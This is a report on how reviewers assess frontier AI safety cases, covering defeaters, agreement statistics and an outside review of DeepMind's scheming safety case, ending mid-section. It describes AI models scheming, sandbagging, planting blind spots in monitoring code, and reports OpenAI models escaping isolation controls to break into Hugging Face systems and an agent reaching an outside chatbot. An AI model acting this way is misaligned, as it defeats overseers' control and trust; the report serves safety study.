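# How reliably can reviewers judge frontier AI safety cases?

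## What is a safety case, and what must its reviewer judge?

In a safety case, the developer of a system sets out step by step, with evidence, why people can use it safely for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Companies in the nuclear, rail and oil industries have written safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write them too. A reviewer must then decide whether to believe the argument. The reviewer may be a colleague of the people who wrote it, an outside auditor, a company board or a regulator, and their decision can determine whether a model is released to the public.

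*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Test results or a checklist of good practice do not meet that burden alone, because the developer also has to explain why the results are enough.

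### A small case for an AI model

The tree below adapts an illustration from Buhl and colleagues. It is about an imaginary model, M, that anyone with a free online account will be able to use.

```
TOP CLAIM: M is safe enough for public access for one year.
(Chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people:
 below 1 in 10 million per year.)
|
+-- INFERENCE: M could cause such an event only by crossing
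    one of two capability red lines. It crosses neither now,
    and it will cross neither during the year.
    |
    +-- SUB-CLAIM 1: M cannot give serious help in making
    |   a biological weapon.
    |     EVIDENCE: test results; report by outside testers
    |
    +-- SUB-CLAIM 2: M cannot carry out a major cyberattack.
    |     EVIDENCE: test results; report by outside testers
    |
    +-- SUB-CLAIM 3: A year of better prompting and added tools
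        will not take M over either line.
          EVIDENCE: forecast from past trends
```

This is an inability argument: M is safe because it could not do serious harm even if it tried. The evidence supports the sub-claims, and the inference links them to the top claim.

Engineers mostly draw such trees in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard, emphasizes the written justification for each step, which can be long. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, emphasizes the structure, so a reader can often understand the general argument from the diagram alone. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) says the two otherwise differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows.

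### How the method reached AI developers

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Assurance in such industries had mostly meant following design rules, but rules written after one accident do little to guard against a different one. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

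Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk from their models. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that much was lost when safety cases were adapted for AI. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test flights ended without a crash. Most published work on AI safety cases starts from a finished model and argues that tests found nothing wrong with it, which gives reviewers a narrower body of evidence.

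OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company relies on at each stage from training to public release. A model must now pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before staff can use it in ordinary work and again before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI has committed to stopping training or withholding the model, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An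 internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

The tree for M would not work for a model that can do serious harm, because the developer would have to argue about what the model will do rather than what it can do. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests suggest no propensity to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect subversive reasoning. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a log that records no attempts is weak evidence if the monitoring would have missed them.

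Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, expects reviewers to approve models they should stop, because they will be judging confusing documents without agreed principles and under heavy pressure to let development continue. Checking this forecast against evidence takes some care, because "the reviewer approved the case" can mean several things.

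### What the reviewer has to judge

A reviewer must judge whether the argument is valid, meaning that the top claim follows if every sub-claim is true. M's argument is invalid if there is a third route to mass harm, however good the tests of biology and hacking are. Rushby stresses that logic lets people examine reasoning separately from its subject matter, so a reviewer who knows no biology can still find this fault. But the sub-claims in a safety argument usually make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and Rushby finds no generally accepted method for assessing such arguments. Sometimes the argument for a claim is missing. Feakins and colleagues cite a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

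Judging the evidence takes other skills. The reviewer must judge whether the testers pushed M hard enough to bring out what it can do, and how well a result on a practice network predicts performance on a real one. Buhl and colleagues want the evaluation report to include the method and the test script as well as the results, which would at least give a reviewer something to check.

Omissions are harder, since nothing on the page marks the place where something is missing. Hawkins works through a case for an insulin pump whose hazard log has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. A developer could deal with all three perfectly and still sell a pump that injures people in a fourth way. Rushby's aviation example has the same weak point. A component may be safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, but this covers everything only if the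 aircraft has no other mode of operation. (Reviewers who look for gaps like these are looking for defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.)

The reviewer must also judge how confident to be overall, and small doubts matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the argument for M holds, and thinks that if it fails, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year. The remaining 5% of doubt alone adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, 500 times the limit in the top claim. With these numbers, the reviewer would have to be at least 99.99% sure of the argument before endorsing the claim as written, and it is hard to see how reading a document could make anyone that sure.

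Whether to use the system is a separate decision that depends on factors outside the safety case. A company's board may weigh the model's benefits, or what a competitor will release if the company holds back. Westover argues that when a company's security is poor, even building a model it never deploys can be dangerous, because someone may steal the model. A reviewer can therefore accept a safety case and still advise against release.

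### Bad arguments for safe systems, and the reverse

A flaw in the argument does not show that the system is dangerous. Hawkins separates two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as records of a failure that the developer claims cannot happen. An undercutting challenge is an objection only to the link between the support and the conclusion, so the conclusion may still be true. If M's testers used a broken script, sub-claim 2 loses its support, but M may still be very bad at hacking.

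Airliner software shows that a system can be safe without a written argument for its safety. The industry's guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit rationale for them. Even so, Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software (as opposed to faulty requirements).

An argument can also be reasonable when the reviewer accepts it and still have a false conclusion. M's developer might test honestly, allow generously for a year of improvement, and then see someone discover a prompting technique in the third month that uses up the whole allowance. Other safety cases have both a poor argument and a false conclusion. Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found, as Hawkins recounts, that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors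 and had missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how consistently different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, judge the same case. Accuracy is how closely their judgements match the truth about the argument or the system. Two reviewers with the same training and blind spot can agree on every case and still be wrong each time. Disagreement is more informative, because if one reviewer approves a case and another refuses it, one of them has made a mistake.

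The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 20 safety cases:

| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A approves | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A refuses | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 12 + 3 = 15 cases, or 75%. But A approves three cases in four and B seven in ten, so they would often agree even if they never opened the documents. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

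kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, A and B would both approve 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both refuse 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so theirs is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. One of them must be wrong in each of their five disagreements, so they gave at least five wrong verdicts between them.

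Correcting for chance matters most when reviewers approve nearly everything. Suppose A and B both approve 17 of the 20 cases, A alone refuses two, and B alone refuses one, so they never refuse the same case. They now agree 85% of the time, more than before, but chance agreement is 86%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores, such as a confidence rating from 0 to 100, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. Suppose 60 units of variance come from differences between cases, 15 from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, and 25 from everything else. The intraclass correlation is 60 / (60 + 15 + 25) = 0.60. Some researchers leave out the harshness term, reasoning that a uniformly strict reviewer still ranks the cases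 correctly, and get 60 / (60 + 25) = 0.71. The lower figure is the relevant one for a safety decision with a fixed pass mark, because a harsh reviewer can fail a case that a lenient one passes.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

A reviewer can err by approving a case whose conclusion is not justified (false acceptance) or by rejecting one whose conclusion is justified (false rejection). Counting either kind of error requires knowing the right answer, and with catastrophic risks we can seldom learn it from events.

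Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 100 models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during its year of use, which is a thousand times the limit in M's top claim. The chance that any of the 100 causes a catastrophe is about 1%, so the year will very probably pass without one even though every approval was wrong. If the absence of catastrophes were the only evidence, it would take about 30 million model-years to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year. Wrong rejections are even harder to detect, because nobody finds out how a rejected model would have behaved after release. Even an accident does not prove that the reviewer was wrong to approve the model, because a small risk that was rightly judged acceptable will occasionally lead to one.

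Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but they have the same accident-free records to judge from as everyone else.

Reviewers can more often find out whether claims lower in the tree were true. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That would have disproved a sub-claim that those controls would hold. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to OpenAI, as reported by 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran on for about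 two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A reviewer's estimate of how fast the company would react could be scored against those times.

Experimenters can also plant flaws in an argument and count how many the reviewers find. This directly measures how accurately reviewers judge the argument, though a reviewer who finds every planted flaw may still miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

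## How does listing defeaters structure a review?

Safety engineers have a more methodical way to review a safety case than reading it through and saying whether it seems convincing. They go through the case piece by piece and write down every defeater, or reason for doubt, that they can find. For each one, someone then has to show that the doubt is mistaken, fix the fault it exposes, or openly accept the risk. The verdict depends on how each doubt was handled, so other people can check how the reviewer reached it.

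### Three kinds of defeater

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. Its example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

| Kind | Target | Effect if it is right | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The claim | The claim is false | Harry renounced his citizenship |
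| Undermining | The evidence | The evidence is unreliable | Harry was really born in London |
| Undercutting | The inference | The claim may be false even if the evidence is good | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda |

Only the rebutting defeater shows that Harry is not British. If he was born in London, he may well be British, and if his parents are foreign, he may have gained citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom. But any of the three defeaters is enough to stop a careful reader from accepting the claim on the basis of this argument.

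Some writers use only two kinds of defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, count weak evidence as a form of undercutting. Separating undermining from undercutting is useful because they need different repairs. If M's testers used a broken script, which undermines the evidence, they can fix it and run the tests again. If the tests were sound but do not show what the developer claims, repeating them will not help.

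### From Bacon to Assurance 2.0

Most safety arguments have the form "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …". The list ends in dots because, as Goodenough and colleagues point out, nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that it gives good grounds for a conclusion that new information could still overturn. Toulmin argued in 1958 that practical arguments work this way and that formal logic misrepresents them. John Pollock later distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters.

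Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, combined this work with Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people should establish a theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. In their method, eliminative argumentation, people start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason for believing it. Engineers have used it on real systems, including the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

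Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, keeps the usual positive argument that the system is safe and attaches defeaters to it. Its standard of belief, indefeasibility, requires the reviewer to be sure that the developer has dealt with every known doubt and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers should search the argument for defeaters and log them, as they already do for hazards in a design.

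### What happens to a doubt

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any node of the tree, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or the written justification for a step. The doubt may start as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but someone must later dismiss it or refine it into a specific objection. If they refine it, they must then build a small argument for or against the objection, with its own evidence.

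If the defeater is mistaken, the original argument stands. If it is right, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system too. The remaining option is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt, which requires a written justification that the risk is tolerable given the likelihood and severity of the harm.

The small tree for M in the previous section gives a reviewer 13 places to stop and look for defeaters: the top claim, the inference beneath it, three sub-claims, five items of evidence, and the three unwritten inferences that link the evidence to the sub-claims. A reviewer reading straight through would probably miss the unwritten inferences. Reviewers are also most likely to notice a third route to mass harm if they stop at the top inference, where the developer assumes there are only two.

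In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend several passes by different people. The team that wrote the case goes first, with aids such as checklists, automated searches by language models, and "pre-mortems", in which people suppose that the case has failed and ask why. Colleagues who did not work on the case go next, followed by outsiders. The developer revises the case after each pass. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a series of workshops for the same purpose.

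### One open defeater blocks the top claim

In Assurance 2.0 a claim can be true, false or unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported. A parent claim counts as true only if all the claims beneath it do, so the effect travels up to the top of the tree:

```
TOP CLAIM: M is safe enough for public access.    UNSUPPORTED
|
+-- SUB-CLAIM 1: M cannot give serious help       true
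|   in making a biological weapon.
|
+-- SUB-CLAIM 2: M cannot carry out a major       UNSUPPORTED
|   cyberattack.
|     |
|     +-- DEFEATER: The test script was broken.   open
|
+-- SUB-CLAIM 3: A year of improvement will       true
    not take M over either line.
```

If the reviewer confirms that the script was broken, sub-claim 2 is still only unsupported, not false. Concluding that M can hack because the argument that it cannot has failed would be a fallacy called denying the antecedent. A claim becomes false only when a defeater directly negates it, which Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater. For example, sub-claim 2 is false if someone shows that M can carry out a major cyberattack. Even then, the top claim is only unsupported, because M might be safe for a reason that the developer did not give.

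Two details of the scheme could mislead a hurried reader. First, the supporting software treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to ticking off each step, because a defeater records why somebody objected, but a step nobody has examined then looks the same as one that passed. Second, the rules treat an accepted residual doubt as if it were false, so accepting a doubt returns the top claim to "true", just as refuting it would. A company board that looked only at the top of the tree could not tell whether the developer had refuted the doubts or accepted them unresolved.

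Engineers disagree about whether outside reviewers should see the defeaters, or doubts, that the developer has already refuted. A colleague of Rushby's holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", which suggests leaving them out. But a reviewer who shares one of those doubts will want to know how the developer resolved it. The software can show or hide refuted defeaters, so a reviewer could first look for defeaters without seeing the developer's list and then compare the two.

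### Fifty failed tests

Suppose that the developer claims M cannot break into a company's network unaided, because it failed all 50 test tasks of that kind.

To look for a rebutting defeater, the reviewer asks whether anyone has seen M break in unaided. A security researcher has posted a log in which M seems to do so. The developer obtains the full session record and finds that the researcher had given M a working administrator password. M had help, so the defeater is mistaken and does not refute the claim.

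Next the reviewer asks whether M failed all 50 tasks. The reviewer finds in the transcripts that the tool M used to run commands had crashed in 12 of them, so M could not attempt those tasks. This undermining defeater is correct, and only 38 of the 50 failures count. After the developer repairs the tool and repeats the 12 tasks, M fails them all, and the reviewer closes the defeater.

The undercutting defeater is harder to deal with. Even if M failed 50 fair tests, it may be able to break in occasionally. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has a 36% chance of failing all 50 tests (0.98^50). An attacker who ran that model 200 times would have a 98% chance of getting in at least once.

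Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence by how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. If M can never break in, 50 failures are certain, so the result favors "never" over "2% of the time" by less than 3 to 1, but over "10% of the time" by almost 200 to 1. The tests are therefore good evidence that M is not a competent hacker, but poor evidence that it will never succeed.

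The developer responds by running 3,000 more attempts, and M fails every one. This shows, with 95% confidence, that M succeeds in fewer than about 1 attempt in 1,000, and the developer rewrites the claim to say so. Somebody might still make thousands of attempts, but the developer accepts that residual doubt because its monitoring would suspend an account after a few dozen. The next reviewer can challenge this reasoning, for instance by pointing out that an attacker can open many accounts. The calculation also depends on the test networks being no harder to enter than real ones, which the reviewer can question too.

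Some residual doubts are close to impossible to assess. Barrett and colleagues examine a published template for a cybersecurity case. One of its claims is that monitoring will detect every novel AI-enabled attack within a day. But attackers hide, and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. To accept this doubt properly, somebody would have to estimate the harm from kinds of attack nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suspect the same difficulty will arise with other AI risks, and suggest putting more weight on resilience.

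### Which doubts to tackle first

Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to resolve every defeater, but the order matters because time is usually short. Barrett and colleagues add that if the model is already in use, finding a fatal flaw sooner means less exposure to it. They consider how likely each defeater is to be right, how much work it would take to settle, how far it would lower confidence in the top claim, and whether it would break the logic of the argument. Other things being equal, reviewers should start with the defeaters that are most likely to be right and those that take the least work to investigate.

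Starting with the defeater most likely to be right can conflict with starting with the one that is quickest to settle. Suppose defeater A has a 70% chance of being right and takes ten days to settle, while defeater B has a 20% chance and takes one day. A reviewer who starts with A will need 10.3 days on average to find a real flaw or finish the list (10 days, plus a 30% chance of needing one more). Starting with B takes 9 days on average (1 day, plus an 80% chance of needing ten more), so B should go first even though it is probably a false alarm. But if the company will release the model in exactly ten days, the reviewer should start with A, because a day spent on B leaves too little time to settle A.

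The likelihoods are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play different experts and judge how likely eight defeaters from the cybersecurity template were. The estimate was 19% for the defeater that models might scheme and resist fine-tuning. The other seven fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to rank by likelihood, so reviewers would have to rank them by cost and potential damage.

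### Catalogs and cards

A reviewer facing a blank page will tend to think of familiar problems. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to supply a wider list. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments with defeaters attached. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters. The search, together with the team's own work on small drones, produced six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers labeled the defeaters independently, then compared and merged their labels into seven categories:

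- logical fallacies
- operating context, such as faults, human error and weather
- invalid evidence
- faulty requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as having no backup
- adversaries
- uncertainty

In one of the drone arguments, the claim is that the battery has enough charge to complete the flight. The defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated", which is specific enough for someone to check.

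The taxonomy is based on only six arguments, all about physical systems with software in them, so it may miss problems peculiar to frontier models. Gohar and colleagues themselves warn that people who follow fixed categories may stop looking for anything new. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues is closer to AI practice. One of its questions is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout the case. For example, "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning in the claims near the top than in the tests that support them.

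The same team later designed a standard form for recording each defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several previously published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. A completed card records the claim in doubt, the source of the doubt, why it matters, and the expertise of the people who raised it. It also describes the conditions that trigger the problem, the part of the system affected, the remedy, and the remaining risk.

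One sample card describes a drone that combines radar, camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card's remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the card shows the trigger and the remedy together, a reviewer can quickly see that the remedy deals with glare but does nothing obvious about cloud.

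The team evaluated the form by completing cards for this drone and a circuit made of DNA, and published 12 more cards as examples. This shows that people who understand the form can fill it in for very different systems. The team left user studies for later, so the exercise doesn't show whether reviewers catch more flaws with the cards.

### Does the method improve reviews?

The most direct evidence in these works is an anecdote. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system in which the reviewers discovered that the system might launch a missile inadvertently. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the outsiders' lack of a strong bias toward confirming that the system was safe. This supports using outside reviewers, but it is weak evidence for the value of listing defeaters, because the same people might have found the fault with any method.

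Goodenough and colleagues wrote in 2012 that much work remained to show that their framework was useful in practice, and neither the taxonomy nor the cards had been tested on users. None of these works reports a trial in which some reviewers list defeaters while others judge the same case in their usual way. The argument for the method is mostly theoretical. Listing defeaters should make reviewers examine steps they would otherwise skip, and it should leave a record that someone else can check. Both effects are plausible, but neither guarantees that a reviewer will think of the important objection.

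### When may a reviewer stop?

A search for defeaters has no natural end. Goodenough and colleagues think the best anyone can do is find as many as is reasonable and practicable. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby offers a stricter test, under which the reviewer must be unable to imagine any new information that would change the conclusion. This test is an awkward signal to stop because less imaginative reviewers will pass it sooner.

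Some individual steps do have a clear end point. In eliminative argumentation, a reviewer can mark an inference "Is OK" when its conclusion merely restates its premise, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. In a software example, Goodenough and colleagues define an egregious error as one that makes a piece of code fail every time it runs. If every piece has run successfully once, no piece contains such an error, and that step leaves nothing to doubt. The step from 50 failed tests to "M cannot break in" does leave room for doubt, because the conclusion claims more than the tests showed.

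Two reviewers who search separately can estimate how many defeaters they have both missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds ten defeaters, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first reviewer's defeaters. If the second reviewer finds 40% of all defeaters, there are about 20 in total. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. If both reviewers tend to miss the same defeaters, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but reviewers have only weak grounds for stopping when it is low.

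### What a count of defeaters is worth

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. In their software example, the engineers identified eight and eliminated four, giving 4/8. They insist that this is not the same as 50%, or even 1/2, and that scores from different arguments cannot be compared. The same test of a small program scores 3/4 if the engineers argue about each block of code and 1/2 if they argue about each path through the program, although one doubt remains in both cases.

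The score is also easy to inflate. M's developer could write a separate defeater for each of the 50 test tasks ("M can do task 1", "M can do task 2") and eliminate them all with a single run of the tests. If the only other defeater is the objection that failing 50 tasks does not show inability, the score is 50/51, even though that one open doubt is enough to defeat the argument. Gohar and colleagues call such practices "defeater hacking", which includes dwelling on minor doubts and leaving out systemic ones to make a case look robust. Goodenough and colleagues agreed that a proper score should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and left that for later work.

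Goodenough and colleagues hold that eliminating a defeater should always raise confidence, but Barrett and colleagues leave open the possibility that it only restores the confidence people had before they thought of the objection. The effect probably depends on the objection. A reviewer who invents a far-fetched doubt and answers it has learned almost nothing about M, but one who thought there was a 30% chance that the testing tool had crashed, and then finds that it worked, has good reason to trust the tests more than before.

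Assurance 2.0's blocking rule is a better defense against padding, because one open defeater blocks the top claim no matter how many others have been answered. But the rule ignores how serious each defeater is, so a quibble about wording blocks the claim just as a broken test does. It may also tempt a developer to leave serious defeaters off the list, since only recorded ones can block the claim. To counter selective lists, Gohar and colleagues suggest drawing defeaters automatically from system logs and records of past failures, and having third parties assess the result.

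## What did outside reviewers find in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The case covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced model at the time. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company and describe their process and findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 work on confidence discussed above, and his co-author Robin Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used for the review.

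### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) made the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They did not try to show that Gemini has good intentions. They argued that even a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could not do severe harm without two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer monitors it, and its ability to use that knowledge. In simplified form, the argument runs:

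```
TOP CLAIM: In deployment Y, model X could not do severe harm,
           even if misaligned.
|
+-- CLAIM A: To do severe harm, a misaligned model needs BOTH
|   top human-level stealth AND basic situational awareness.
|     |
|     +-- STEALTH: People under default oversight cannot do
|     |   severe harm, and oversight of AI is at least as strong.
|     |     EVIDENCE: threat modeling and examples
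|     |
|     +-- AWARENESS: Severe harm takes at least basic awareness.
|           EVIDENCE: expert consensus
|
+-- CLAIM B: Model X lacks AT LEAST ONE of the two.
      |
      +-- STEALTH: X does worse than people on stealth tasks.
      |     EVIDENCE: five tests
      |
      +-- AWARENESS: X fails tasks that call for awareness.
            EVIDENCE: eleven tests
```

If A and B are both true, the top claim follows. DeepMind supported the stealth half of claim A with an analogy to employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. On claim B, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).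 Google judged this to be below its critical level.

DeepMind also published defeaters of its own, and ten of them reappear in the review. Five concern the comparison with employees:

- A model may have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code that people cannot follow.
- It may act faster than its overseers.
- It may have more opportunities to do harm than a person has.
- Staff may check its work less carefully, especially if it produces a great deal of code.
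- The company may save money by keeping oversight weak.

The rest concern the tests. Both sets of tasks may be too hard or too specific to predict real sabotage, and the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy. The model may also have scored badly on both sets because the testers did not bring out its full ability, or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) were therefore unresolved, so a strict reviewer could have returned the case at the start of the review.

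### Four person-months of work

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. Together, they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

After studying the method, each reviewer read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined the scope of the case and drew its own diagram of the system, because DeepMind had not published one. The diagram has eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests cover only the language model.

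Next, the team worked out four routes by which a model used inside Google could cause severe harm:

- A misaligned model writes small blind spots into monitoring code, and a more capable successor exploits them months later.
- Staff rely on AI for so much that nobody understands the systems well enough to intervene.
- A misaligned model attacks directly.
- An employee makes a mistake that puts the model in a position to do damage.

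In one example of the last route, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live operation. The agent proposes a plausible change, a colleague approves it, and the change later causes failures across Google Cloud. The agent needs coding ability for this, but not stealth or situational awareness, so it could happen even if DeepMind's test results are correct.

In another example, an agent escapes from a badly configured test environment. Three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which makes this example look less speculative, although the break-in is not known to have caused harm on the scale the reviewers had in mind.

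Two members then checked the logic of every step. Each took one branch of the argument and then critiqued the other's work. The team also reviewed the cited literature and the test evidence. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion.

### What had DeepMind claimed?

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not judge the case without a threshold, so they chose one: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

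The safety case also did not clearly define the system it covered. "Model X" could mean the language model alone or the model with its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people depend on.

The top claim was also broader than the text supporting it. The text is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but the top claim does not mention scheming. In the abstract, DeepMind described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, whereas the top claim says "could not" without qualification. The reviewers asked DeepMind what it meant and understood that the breadth was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The safety case therefore depended much more on the assumption about oversight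 than a reader of the abstract would expect.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph with the employee analogy. They then looked for counterexamples and found two they considered especially clear.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed, so one change to an important system was enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

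The reviewers' best counterexample to DeepMind's premise is the CrowdStrike outage, but its force depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which DeepMind did not define. The outage contradicts the premise under the reviewers' interpretation, which sets a threshold of $1 billion. Knight Capital's $460 million loss falls below that threshold, so it does not contradict the premise. Under DeepMind's looser description, even CrowdStrike might not count, since it is debatable whether the outage significantly harmed humanity.

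Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a saboteur has to hide what they are doing. This reply has some force for a plot that needs months of secret work, but less for a single harmful change, which a saboteur could pass off as an honest mistake. And if DeepMind meant the broad version of its top claim, the claim covers accidents anyway.

The evidence on situational awareness was also weak. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires it. The reviewers found that one supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not establish how much. The other also describes failures that require no awareness.

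### What the tests could show

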